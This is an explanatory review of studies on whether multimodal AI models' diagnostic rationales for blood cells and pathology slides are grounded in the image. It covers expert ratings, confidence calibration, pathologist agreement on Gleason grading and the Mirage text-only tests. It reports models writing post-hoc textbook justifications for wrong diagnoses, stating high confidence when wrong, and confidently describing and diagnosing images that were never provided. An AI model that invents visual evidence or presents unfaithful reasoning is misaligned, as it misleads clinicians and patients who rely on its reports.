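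The team first tested whether general models could recognize cells from blood, bone marrow and cervical samples. Without example images, the models mostly couldn't. The team measured performance with the weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the cells of each type without mislabeling others as that type. On bone marrow cells, the best general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.09. Random guessing scores 0.05, and a specialized program had reached 0.75.

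GPT-4o scored 0.22 on 11 types of blood cell, so the team fine-tuned it on labeled images. Its score rose to 0.74 with 100 images of each type and then leveled off. A small classifier built on DinoBloom, a model specialized in blood cells, reached 0.87 with the same number of images. On blood cells from another laboratory, the version of GPT-4o trained on 200 images per type scored only 0.50.

Each training example paired an image with only the name of the cell, according to the supplement by Kukuljan and colleagues. Fine-tuning therefore gave GPT-4o practice in naming cells but not in explaining the names. Its way of writing explanations came from its original training, when it could barely tell these cells apart.

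### Ratings of 110 rationales

The team asked the fine-tuned model to choose a cell type and explain the choice in detail, including which parts of the cell it considered and which other labels might be correct. For each of the 11 types, they randomly selected five cells the model had named correctly and five it had named wrongly. One co-author, an expert in cell morphology, classified each of the 110 cells without knowing whether the model had been right. The expert then read the model's rationale and rated how well it matched the cell, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (misleading or completely incorrect).

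The expert gave the 55 rationales for right answers an average rating of 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 55 for wrong answers averaged 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the expert rated 16 or 17 of them (30%) poor or misleading. For the wrong-answer average to be 2.8, the other 38 or so must have averaged about 2, the rating for "good".

Most of the fine-tuned model's mistakes were between similar cell types, such as neighboring stages of neutrophil development. As neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, mature, the nucleus changes from round in a myelocyte to kidney-shaped in a metamyelocyte to lobed in a mature segmented neutrophil. A metamyelocyte shares many features with a myelocyte, so a rationale can describe most of the cell accurately and still support the wrong name.

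In the worse cases, the model described features that the cell didn't have. It called a metamyelocyte's kidney-shaped nucleus segmented, and it described an eosinophil's granules, which are normally coarse and orange-red, as fine and non-eosinophilic. Kukuljan and colleagues conclude that the model often wrote a textbook description of the cell type it had predicted. In the study by Ferber and colleagues, GPT-4V's explanations also matched its answers.

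The examples are also consistent with the model misreading the nucleus as segmented and choosing its answer for that reason. Its rationale would then be ungrounded but causally faithful, since it would describe the mistake that produced the answer. If the model chose the name first and added the matching features afterward, the rationale would be neither grounded nor causally faithful. The expert's ratings can't distinguish these cases because the model could write the same sentence in both.

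The textbook account also makes the excellent ratings less informative. A program that named the cell and then printed the standard textbook entry for that name would probably get much the same pattern of ratings as GPT-4o. When the name was right, the entry would fit most cells well and earn a 1 or 2. A wrong name would produce an entry that fit fairly well if the two cell types look alike and badly if they don't. In either case, the text would contain nothing that a reader couldn't find by looking up the predicted cell in an atlas.

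### How many errors the ratings would catch

Suppose a model makes 1,000 diagnoses and gets 200 wrong. If 30% of the rationales for those errors look bad to a reader, they flag 60 errors and miss 140.

The flags would be reliable. None of the 55 rationales for right answers can have received a 4 or a 5, because a single 4 would have raised the standard deviation to about 0.4. If the same is true of all 800 right answers, every flagged diagnosis is wrong, and the error rate among the 940 unflagged diagnoses is 15%, compared with 20% for all diagnoses. Flagging everything rated below excellent would catch more errors, but it would also flag roughly 80 of the right answers, judging by their average rating of 1.1.

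This calculation assumes that the 30% carries over to new cases, but it may not. With 55 wrong answers in the sample, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 43%, which would mean catching between 40 and about 85 of the 200 errors. The team also sampled the same number of errors from every cell type, whereas a model in use would make most of its errors on types that are common or hard to tell apart. If most of those errors are confusions between neighboring types, fewer than 30% of the rationales may look bad.

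The absence of false alarms may not hold elsewhere either. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* reports that GPT-4V gave flawed rationales in 35.5% of the cases it answered correctly in a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, most often because it had misread the image. At that rate, flagging every flawed rationale among the 800 right answers would produce 284 false alarms. "Flawed" is a broader category than "poor or misleading", so the two studies don't directly conflict, but an auditor who flags every flaw should expect many false alarms.

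The biggest assumption is about the reader. Kukuljan and colleagues' expert classified each cell before seeing the model's rationale. Any disagreement between the two labels would have been enough to flag a possible error, and would have exposed many of the 140 errors that pass in the calculation. The order may also have widened the gap between 1.1 and 2.8, since a reader who already disagrees with a diagnosis is likely to judge the argument for it more harshly. The article doesn't report how often the expert's own labels were right. To measure the effect of the rationale itself, a study would have to compare readers who see only the model's answer with readers who also see its explanation, as some trials with clinicians have done.

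A second rater would also have helped. In *Assessing the capabilities of AI-based large language models (AI-LLMs)*, four pathologists scored chatbots' interpretations of 12 tissue images, and most correlations between their scores were between 0.68 and 0.85. A second expert would therefore probably have confirmed the large difference between right and wrong answers, but might have changed quite a few rationales from "fair" to "poor" or the reverse.

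### Scoring explanations without an expert

An error signal is most useful to someone who can't classify the image independently. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, looked for one in answers to questions about photographs and exam images. They calculated two scores for each explanation. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image and then answered them. The score is the share of details that it confirmed. For contrastiveness, the program removed the names of the possible answers from the explanation $E$ and estimated how strongly the remaining text supports the chosen answer $a_0$ compared with all the options:

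$$S_{\text{contr}}(E) = \frac{P(E \text{ supports } a_0)}{\sum_j P(E \text{ supports } a_j)}.$$

In one example, a model wrongly answered that it was noon in a photo of a building with a clock. The explanation mentioned the clock, the light and the shadows, but not the time on the clock. It supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and the correct answer, "afternoon", with 0.72, so its contrastiveness was only 0.57. GPT-4o confirmed half of the visual details, which gave a fidelity of 0.50. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is low enough to be a clear warning about the explanation, even though it reads well.

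Across three models and three sets of questions, the product of the two scores averaged 0.16 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A score for common-sense plausibility differed by only 0.01. People who couldn't see the images were 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the model was right when He and colleagues showed them the product. But for GPT-4o's answers about photos taken by blind people, the product was slightly lower when the answer was right, though that difference could be due to chance.

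Contrastiveness addresses the problem of neighboring cell types, because a description that fits a myelocyte and a metamyelocyte equally well should score low even if every detail is true. But the method needs a verifier that can read the image. GPT-4o would be a poor choice for blood cells because it could hardly recognize them without fine-tuning.

### Feature scores and stated confidence

Kukuljan and colleagues also asked models to report their reasons as numbers. After naming a cell, each model had to divide 100 points among a given list of 19 features according to how much each feature had contributed to its decision. The team averaged the scores over the cells each model had named correctly.

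The models sensibly gave weight to nuclear segmentation for segmented neutrophils and to cell size for platelets, the small cell fragments that help blood to clot. But they did not consistently give weight to granules for eosinophils, although experts recognize eosinophils largely by their granules. They also rated nucleoli as important for platelets, which have neither nucleoli nor a nucleus. The lack of nucleoli could be a clue, but a much weaker one than the lack of a nucleus, because many mature blood cells also have no visible nucleoli.

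The questionnaire listed platelets and thrombocytes as separate features, although they are the same thing, and it forced the models to distribute all 100 points even if the list left out what had mattered. More fundamentally, nobody removed the granules from an image to see whether the answer changed, so even sensible scores would show only that the explanations matched expert judgment, not that the features they cited had caused the answers.

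The models' stated confidence was little better as a warning of errors. The team had GPT-4o convert each model's stated certainty into a five-point score, then compared the scores with whether the answers were right. The correlation was 0.03 for the original GPT-4o, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.002 for Llama 3.2. The fine-tuned GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.20, but it had also become more confident overall, including when it was wrong. Its confidence had a correlation of -0.01 with the expert's ratings, so it did not indicate whether the explanation fit the cell.

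Tests on tissue show that the usefulness of stated confidence varies with the model and the prompt. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, had two open Google models sort 10,004 H&E patches from colorectal tissue into nine types and give their confidence in each answer. They measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so chance gives 0.50. MedGemma, which Google had tuned for medicine, gave the same confidence for 96% of the patches and scored 0.50. Gemma 3, the general model it was built from, scored 0.70. MedGemma's confidence also became useful when they structured the prompt differently, or when they used five different prompts and checked whether the answers agreed. Neither model classified more than about 40% of the patches correctly,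 so neither was close to clinical use.

Models are commonly overconfident on other medical images too. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) found that six models reading brain scans stated an average confidence of 0.82 to 0.97 when they were wrong, and the most accurate model was also the most confident in its errors. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that larger models and different prompts did not solve the problem. Training can help. A training method in *Just how sure are you?* (2026) separated MedGemma's right and wrong answers well on two sets of medical questions, but not on a third, where the model was right only 23% of the time.

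### Rationales for wrong diagnoses on tissue

The direct comparison that Kukuljan and colleagues made for cells is hard to find for tissue. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) could have made this comparison in *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*. They gave GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, H&E images of 459 cases from textbooks of oral pathology. GPT-4o diagnosed 18.7% correctly and o3 31.6%. Two pathologists rated the descriptions that accompanied correct diagnoses on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 7.95 for GPT-4o and 8.67 for o3. A few descriptions received only a 2, so a correct diagnosis could come with a mostly inaccurate description.

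Every description that came with a wrong diagnosis automatically received a zero. The two models produced 687 such descriptions, and the zeros don't measure how convincing or accurate the descriptions were. The rule also made the raters look more consistent than they were. Their agreement was 0.992 (out of 1) with the automatic zeros included and 0.874 without them.

Aubreville and colleagues checked the descriptions that came with wrong diagnoses but didn't report them separately. They tested ChatGPT 5.0 on 35 slides of animal tissue, and a pathologist judged its descriptions of 13 features per slide. When the model was given only the slide, 336 of the 455 descriptions were wrong, and only two of the 35 diagnoses were right. Even if all 26 descriptions for those two slides were wrong, at least 310 of the 429 that came with wrong diagnoses (72%) were wrong too. On this evidence, descriptions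 behind wrong diagnoses were much less accurate than in the cytology study, perhaps because the model often failed to examine the relevant part of the slide. Aubreville and colleagues also note that it never declined to give a diagnosis. Two right diagnoses are too few for a useful comparison between the descriptions behind right and wrong answers.

*Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) offers a closer parallel to the textbook descriptions of blood cells. A pathologist reviewed 28 reasoning traces from GIANT, a system that lets a model explore whole-slide images of cancer. In some traces, the model settled on a diagnosis early and reinterpreted contradictory findings to fit it. A reader who saw only the reinterpreted findings would have little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

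All of these models are now old, and newer ones have learned far more about what tissue should look like. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on H&E images from a teaching collection in November 2026. The four models correctly classified 83.2% to 93.2% of statements about the architecture and cells of a case, half of which were false. Without the images, they still classified 63.7% to 83.0% correctly. The true statements were standard criteria for the correct diagnosis, and nobody had marked them on the individual images. A model could therefore do well by recognizing the disease and recalling its textbook features, without confirming that each feature was visible.

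The diagnoses were less stable. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to choose among ten diagnoses, ten times per case, with the options in a different order each time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged 78.3% accuracy but diagnosed only 61.7% of the cases correctly in all ten versions. When the order of the options changes a diagnosis, a rationale that mentions only the tissue leaves out part of the cause.

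The kind of mistake also affects error detection. A classic look-alike of the correct disease shares many of its visible features, as neighboring blood cells do. When the options included one, the open models chose it in 26.6% of their wrong answers on average, and the four newer commercial models chose it in 33.2% to 45.1%. If better models make fewer gross mistakes and proportionally more look-alike errors, the rationales for their remaining errors will be harder to tell from good rationales, even when more of the individual statements are true.

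## How far pathologists agree on their reasons

Kukuljan and colleagues scored rationales against one expert's judgment, and Hong and colleagues used three experts. These judgments are a reliable standard only if other experts would mostly agree with them, and even on the diagnosis, agreement depends on the disease. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* describes a large American study in which Elmore and colleagues had 115 pathologists sort breast lesions from a set of 240 into benign, atypical (abnormal but not cancer), DCIS and invasive. Overall agreement was 75.3%, and the pathologists called atypical lesions DCIS 17.1% of the time. *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation* reports a smaller study in which 21 participants, some still in training, matched an expert consensus on 91% of invasive cancers but only 35% of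 DCIS cases.

Some of this disagreement is not error, because the line between atypia and low-grade DCIS is a threshold on a continuum. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* argues that pathologists can defend different readings of the same lesion. An auditor who fails a model for classifying such a lesion differently would have to fail many pathologists by the same standard.

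These figures cover only pathologists' conclusions. Their reasons are harder to study because most image collections store only the diagnosis. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, built a collection that also stores the reasons.

### Nine descriptions of prostate cancer

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how far the tumor has lost the structure of normal glands. The Gleason system originally had five patterns, but later revisions merged the first two into the third. In pattern 3 the tumor still forms separate glands. In pattern 4 the glands are fused, poorly formed or cribriform, and in pattern 5 hardly any gland structure is left. For the small tissue cores in this study, the Gleason score is the most extensive pattern plus the highest one, so a core that is mostly pattern 3 with some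 pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7.

To standardize the reasons, the team started from a published description of the system. A specialist in urological pathology shortened it and split it into items, and a panel of nine specialists updated the wording. The final list had 32 detailed descriptions grouped under nine broader ones, each tied to exactly one Gleason pattern.

The study involved 54 pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience. Most worked on the descriptions, and the final dataset contains the work of 42. For each of 1,015 cores, three pathologists outlined areas and chose descriptions for them from a list. If nothing on the list fit, they could write their own text, which the team then converted to the nearest listed item.

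The team showed the pathologists an area of an image that others had already graded and asked them to explain the grade, though they could use descriptions from another pattern if they disagreed. This must have raised their agreement on the grade. It also put them in much the same position as a model that explains a diagnosis after stating it. Their annotations are good evidence of which reasons pathologists accept for a grade, but weaker evidence of how they would have reached that grade on their own.

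### Agreement on the grade and on the reasons

Mittmann and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is how often pairs of raters agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If pairs agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.6. The team asked only whether each pathologist had used a label anywhere on the core, so two pathologists could count as agreeing even if they had applied it to different places. The 2024 preprint of the same study lists the values.

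| Pattern | Kappa for the pattern | Description | Kappa for the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | Separate, individual glands | 0.71 |
| 3 | | Compressed or angular glands | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.68 | Poorly formed or fused glands | 0.53 |
| 4 | | Cribriform glands | 0.43 |
| 4 | | Glomeruloid glands (a tuft of cells inside a gland) | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.79 | Solid groups of tumor cells | 0.55 |
| 5 | | Cords of cells | 0.53 |
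| 5 | | Comedonecrosis | 0.35 |
| 5 | | Single cells | 0.18 |

Pathologists agree on only one description nearly as much as they agree on the patterns. They agree less on the others, including cribriform glands and comedonecrosis. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, cite studies that link both of these features to worse outcomes for patients.

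*Histological interpretation of differentiated vulvar intraepithelial neoplasia (dVIN) remains challenging* cites criticism that kappa doesn't properly account for how common a diagnosis is, which matters here because several of these descriptions are rare. But a simpler count also suggests low agreement. For comedonecrosis, single cells, glomeruloid glands and compressed glands, 88% to 95% of the pixels with the label got it from only one of the three pathologists.

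The pixel counts also show how often pathologists reach the same grade for different reasons. All three pathologists chose the same pattern for 61.3% of the tissue pixels, the same broad description for 45.4%, and the same detailed description for 30.0%. Pathologists who agree on the description also agree on the pattern, so of the pixels where all three agreed on the grade, they disagreed on the broad reason in about 26% and on the detailed reason in about 51%. These pixels include benign tissue, which had nothing to describe, so the disagreement within tumors must be higher.

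Some of the disagreement came from how the team stored the annotations. They kept only one description per pixel from each pathologist, and a later outline replaced an earlier one of the same or a lower pattern. Comedonecrosis often lies inside a solid group of tumor cells, so both descriptions can be true of the same spot. In 55% of the pixels labeled comedonecrosis, at least one pathologist had chosen "solid groups". Other disagreements were about where to draw a border. When all three pathologists chose different labels for a pixel, one of them had usually left it as benign tissue.

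The detailed list includes crowded glands twice, as "lying very closely together" under pattern 3 and as "very close together" under pattern 4. A pathologist who notices crowded glands therefore has to decide the grade before choosing the reason. Kappa for the pattern 3 item was 0.02. If a model writes "the glands are crowded", it gives a reason that experts accept for either grade.

The standard also depends on which pathologists set it. Overall kappa for the nine descriptions ranged from 0.36 in one group of three pathologists to 0.86 in another. The groups saw different images, which probably explains part of the gap, but an auditor who hires only one panel cannot tell whether its members agree more or less than those of other panels would.

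### Soft labels

Dataset creators usually settle such disagreements by majority vote. If two of three pathologists assign a pixel to pattern 4 and the third assigns it to pattern 5, a majority vote records pattern 4 and discards the third opinion. A soft label records two thirds for pattern 4 and one third for pattern 5, and training pushes the model's probabilities toward those shares.

Soft labels help more with reasons than with grades. If the same three pathologists chose cribriform glands, poorly formed glands and solid groups, no description would have a majority, and the pixel couldn't be used for majority-vote training. With the broad descriptions, majority voting would have excluded 13.6% of the tissue pixels. A soft label gives each description a third, so cribriform and poorly formed glands still add up to two thirds for pattern 4.

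But three opinions are a small sample. If 70% of all pathologists would choose pattern 4 and the rest pattern 5, about 22% of three-person panels would choose pattern 5 by majority. A soft label from one of those panels would also be wrong, but it would usually show that the panel disagreed.

Mittmann and colleagues trained an image model called GleasonXAI on the soft labels. It is not a language model. For every pixel it estimates the probability of benign tissue and of each of the nine descriptions, and the text that a pathologist sees comes from the fixed list. The team compared its maps with the pathologists' majority vote by their Dice overlap. For a predicted area $A$ and a reference area $B$,

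$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Two areas of 100 pixels that share 71 have a Dice of 0.71.

On the Gleason patterns, GleasonXAI scored 0.713, and a model trained directly on the grades with the same training formula scored 0.691. Mittmann and colleagues conclude that the explanations came without any loss in quality, which is a little generous because, according to the preprint, a grade-trained model with a different formula scored 0.736. GleasonXAI did beat that model, 0.677 to 0.663, on the team's main measure, which takes the pathologists' split opinions into account. Each model had only three training runs, so the fair conclusion is that learning the reasons reduced performance little, if at all.

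GleasonXAI's reasons were less accurate than its grades. The Dice score on the nine descriptions and benign tissue was 0.643 overall and 0.367 when every class counted equally. The model almost never ranked comedonecrosis, single cells or glomeruloid glands as most probable, because the pathologists had seldom agreed on them. A model that reproduces the consensus this closely will be weakest on the findings that experts dispute, including comedonecrosis, which a reader would particularly want to know about.

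The preprint also reports a larger gap, which deserves some suspicion. With one common training formula, soft labels gave a class-averaged Dice of 0.625 on the patterns and majority votes gave 0.168. But the majority-vote model's overall Dice was lower on the patterns (0.369) than on the descriptions (0.613), although merging nine descriptions into three patterns should make the task easier, so something besides expert disagreement probably lowered its score on the patterns. With a formula better suited to uneven classes, majority votes reached 0.643 on the patterns, so the advantage of soft labels looks real but much smaller.

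### Whether GleasonXAI is faithful by construction

GleasonXAI is close to a concept bottleneck, a design in which a model must first predict concepts that people understand and can then use only those concepts for its answer. The probability of a Gleason pattern $k$ is the sum of the probabilities $p_i$ of its descriptions:

$$P(k) = \sum_{i \in k} p_i.$$

GleasonXAI computes the grade from the image only through the description probabilities, so changing those probabilities changes the grade by a known amount. The step from descriptions to grade is therefore causally faithful by construction, and no experiment is needed to establish this. The same is not true of RECAP-PATH, because its second call still sees the image.

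This guarantee covers only the full set of probabilities, and a pathologist is unlikely to read ten numbers per pixel. Mittmann and colleagues expect users to look at a map of the most probable description. Suppose the model gives solid groups 0.40, cribriform glands 0.35 and poorly formed glands 0.25. The map shows solid groups, a reason for pattern 5, but the grade is pattern 4 because the two kinds of glands are both reasons for pattern 4 and their probabilities add up to 0.60. The displayed reason contradicts the grade, even though the calculation is transparent.

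How the network gets from pixels to descriptions is as opaque as in any other neural network. The output named "cribriform glands" tends to be high where pathologists drew cribriform glands, but it may respond to the holes in the gland or to something that merely accompanies them, such as the scanner or the stain. The network could also recognize the grade first and then spread its probability over the descriptions that belong to that grade. GleasonXAI rarely confused descriptions from different patterns, which fits that possibility, but descriptions within a pattern also look more alike. In DKFZ's *Transparent artificial intelligence improves assessment of prostate cancer aggressiveness*, a statement from the German cancer research center that led the study, Gesa Mittmann says the system explains tissue features "in a similar way to a pathologist". This fairly describes the system's vocabulary,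 but the study did not test whether it finds the features in a similar way.

Zafeiriou and colleagues used the same annotations but dropped the bottleneck. Their system rewrites the output of a pathology image encoder as 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active at any spot. Training on the pathologists' outlines linked 69 of the features to six of the nine descriptions. The other three descriptions had too few spots supported by at least two pathologists. The grading network reads all 2,048 features, so it doesn't have to use the 69 linked to descriptions.

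The team therefore tested whether the network relied on the named features. When they set the named features for a pattern to zero, the network lost between 49% and 98% of its predictions of that pattern. Removing random sets of unnamed features, equal in number and activity, always had a smaller effect, so the named features clearly matter to the grade. But at the low end of that range, about half of the predictions remained, so the features in the displayed description can't have been necessary for those. GleasonXAI's design rules this out, but it also prevents the model from using anything that the list of descriptions leaves out.

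### Eleven pathologists rate four models

A fixed list makes agreement easy to count, but language models write free text. In *Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Waqas, Ullah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 pathologists to rate the reasoning of four models from early 2025: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 15 open questions in the style of a licensing exam, without images. The pathologists didn't know which model wrote each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 12 measures. Five measures covered the quality of the writing, and each of the other seven covered how well the answer used a particular reasoning strategy.

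Four of the seven strategies are fairly close to textbook methods. Algorithmic reasoning means following a decision tree, in which each finding determines the next test. Deductive reasoning means applying a general rule to the case. Hypothetico-deductive reasoning means proposing several diagnoses and narrowing them down, and Bayesian reasoning means weighing the findings against how common each disease is. The other three are pattern recognition (knowing a familiar picture on sight), heuristic reasoning (using shortcuts from experience) and mechanistic insight (arguing from the biology of the disease).

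Gemini had the highest overall score for reasoning, followed by DeepSeek, and both were significantly ahead of the OpenAI models, which did not differ from each other. All four did best on algorithmic and deductive reasoning. They scored lower on Bayesian and heuristic reasoning, but some of the pathologists suggested that a low heuristic score might reflect proper caution, since modern practice discourages jumping to a conclusion from past experience.

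The ranking of the models was clear, but the pathologists often disagreed on individual scores. Waqas and colleagues measured agreement as the share of raters who gave the most common score. It averaged 0.65 for Gemini, 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.42 for o1 and 0.41 for o3-mini. If ten people each picked one of five scores at random, that share would average about 0.38. For three of the four models, then, the pathologists agreed on the exact score only slightly more often than they would by chance. The measure is strict because it treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, and averaging about ten ratings can still produce a reliable ranking. However, one pathologist's score for a single answer is a poor guide to the score another would give.

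Waqas and colleagues take the higher agreement on Gemini as a sign that its answers were easier to interpret. The agreement could also be a side effect of Gemini's high scores, because ratings cluster at the top of the scale when most raters think an answer is very good.

The questions probably made the reasoning harder to rate. Several asked for a single fact, such as the gene behind Peutz-Jeghers syndrome, an inherited disorder. It is hard to judge Bayesian reasoning in an answer like that, or to say what pattern recognition means without a picture. The raters left 23% of the pattern recognition scores blank, compared with less than 1% for the writing criteria. However, two of the 11 pathologists accounted for most of the blanks in the study.

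Experts can agree closely when the question is more concrete. In *Visual recognition limitations in multimodal large language models*, three experts assessed how four models interpreted histology images, and the correlation between the experts' ratings was at least 0.945 for every model. A correlation isn't comparable with the share of identical scores, and this study had only three raters, compared with eleven in the other. Still, whether a model described a tissue correctly is a much better-defined question than whether it reasoned heuristically.

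### Scoring a rationale when experts differ

The most common shortcut is to treat one expert's explanation as the right answer. *PathReasoner-R1* (2026), for example, has a language model score rationales by how well they match a single "gold-standard" explanation. Evidence from prostate cancer suggests this would often penalize a model for giving a reason that another pathologist would have given. It also penalizes a model that reports comedonecrosis when the expert instead recorded the solid group of cells around it.

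A fairer reference would contain the reasons of several pathologists, collected before any of them sees the model's answer or one another's. Soft labels offer a way to score a rationale against this reference. If two of three pathologists cite cribriform glands and one cites poorly formed glands, a rationale that cites only poorly formed glands gets a third of the credit instead of none. However, a rationale could earn full marks by listing all nine descriptions, so the scoring must also penalize false findings, which means someone must check each finding against the image. Agreement among pathologists can't replace this check, because all of them can be wrong, as they were about the number of dividing cells in the invented DCIS patch.

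Disagreement among pathologists also limits how high a score we can expect from a model. An auditor can leave out one pathologist at a time, measure how well that person matches the others, and check whether the model matches them as well. Zafeiriou and colleagues made a similar comparison for grades and found that their system agreed with three pathologists nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The same could be done for reasons, but where kappa is 0.15, a model can match the experts too easily for the result to mean much. A finding that disputed needs a clearer definition first. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes a sensible approach to ten difficult breast biopsies. Thirteen British and Irish specialists read the slides separately, and the group then met twice to discuss the cases.

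Pathologists agree more about which reasons don't support a diagnosis. Those in the Gleason study disagreed mostly about neighboring patterns, and hardly any pathologist would cite separate, well-formed glands as evidence for pattern 5. An auditor can reject a rationale that does so without deciding which of the acceptable reasons is best. This test is less demanding than requiring a model to reason like a pathologist, and a model could pass it by giving a reason that had no influence on its answer.

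## Explanations written without an image: the Mirage and PathBind tests

Asking a model questions without showing it the image is a simple way to test how much its answers depend on the tissue. The share of questions it still gets right is its text-only accuracy. The rationales it writes without the image are also informative, because every visual detail in them must be invented.

### Descriptions of images that did not exist

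In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates. They sent each question to GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models with no picture and no hint that one was missing. The models should have asked for the picture, but they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The team calls such a description a mirage, whereas in an ordinary hallucination a model adds a false detail to an input that exists.

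The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. Evaluators often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves answers about real images. When there was no image, the same instruction raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. Consumer chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than developer interfaces until the team added "Number of attachments: 1" to the message. The scoring was also strict, because GPT-5 counted any reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, even if it described very little.

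Two of the replies answered a request to identify the tissue on a histology slide, although no slide was provided. GPT-5 answered kidney cortex and cited glomeruli and tubules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and cited branching fibers and intercalated discs, the junctions between heart muscle cells. A pathologist would accept either set of findings as good reasons for the tissue named, so both rationales have expert agreement even though neither is grounded in an image.

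Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a nonexistent "pathology image", in a prompt that claimed one image was attached. They did the same for skin moles, heart tracings, brain scans and chest X-rays. Some replies in each category reported a normal finding or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease. Carcinoma and melanoma were among the most frequent diagnoses overall. Cancer is a sensible guess for a pathology image, because doctors usually take tissue when they already suspect disease. But if a slide fails to upload, the clinician may receive a carcinoma report that fits the suspicion on the request form, which makes the error hard to notice.

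### Benchmark scores without images

The team then measured how much of a model's benchmark performance survives without images. They call the result the mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a question set about microscope images, without seeing the images. It scored 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%. Across four models and six question sets, three of them medical, the average mirage score was 70% to 80%.

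These percentages overstate the models' knowledge because the formula counts lucky guesses. One of the sets has only yes-or-no questions. If a model scores 80% on such a set with images and guesses at random without them, its mirage score is still 62.5%. Asadi and colleagues also say that, for every model and question set, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. Their own counts include at least one exception. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images (32.1%) and reached 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points.

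The team also trained a small text-only model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, ReXVQA, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Alibaba had released the base model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the held-out answers. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. The radiologists had not practiced on 100,000 such questions, and the result doesn't show who would do better with a new patient. The model also wrote explanations that the team found comparable to the reference explanations, and sometimes indistinguishable from them.

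GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three question sets tested when the researchers added a sentence telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess and a reason. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if an image were present uses cues in the question that it does not use when told to guess. They acknowledge that this is an inference. The request for a written reason may also have affected the answers. Either way, a test that announces the missing image may underestimate text-only accuracy.

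Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three sets, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the remaining questions are not a fair test of what the model can see. The filter removes questions that are easy for any reason and keeps those with tempting wrong answers. The team therefore recommends the cleaned sets only for comparing models.

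### The same test on pathology questions

In July 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues applied the test to five public sets of pathology questions (*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*). Gemini-3-Pro averaged 76.0% with images and 53.5% without them. GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% and 46.9%. Random guessing would average 32.2%, because two of the sets offer only two possible answers. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro kept 21.3 of the 43.8 points it had scored above that baseline, or about half. Its mirage score would be 70%.

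Even text-only accuracy can mislead. On the yes-or-no questions in one set, GPT-5.4 scored 42.5% without images, below the 50% expected from guessing. Refusals may explain the low score, because a model gets no credit for declining to answer. If so, the best response to a missing image lowers text-only accuracy and makes the image look more useful than it was.

Zhang and colleagues were especially interested in whether training on pathology makes a model use images more. They compared Patho-R1, a pathology model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model its developers started from. On a small test set from PathMMU, a large collection of pathology questions, Patho-R1 was 11.5 points more accurate with images. It was also 17.3 points more accurate without them. The gain from the image is the difference between the two accuracies, so it changed by

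$$11.5 - 17.3 = -5.8 \text{ points}.$$

Training improved Patho-R1's answers mostly by making it better at inferring them from the question. The team uses the term "domain training illusion" for cases where accuracy rises after specialized training but the model's use of the image does not improve proportionally.

The worked example is correct, but it is the least favorable of the comparisons the team made for this pair.

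| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with / without images | Gain | Patho-R1, with / without images | Gain | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMMU, small test set | 51.6% / 30.5% | 21.1 | 63.1% / 47.8% | 15.3 | −5.8 |
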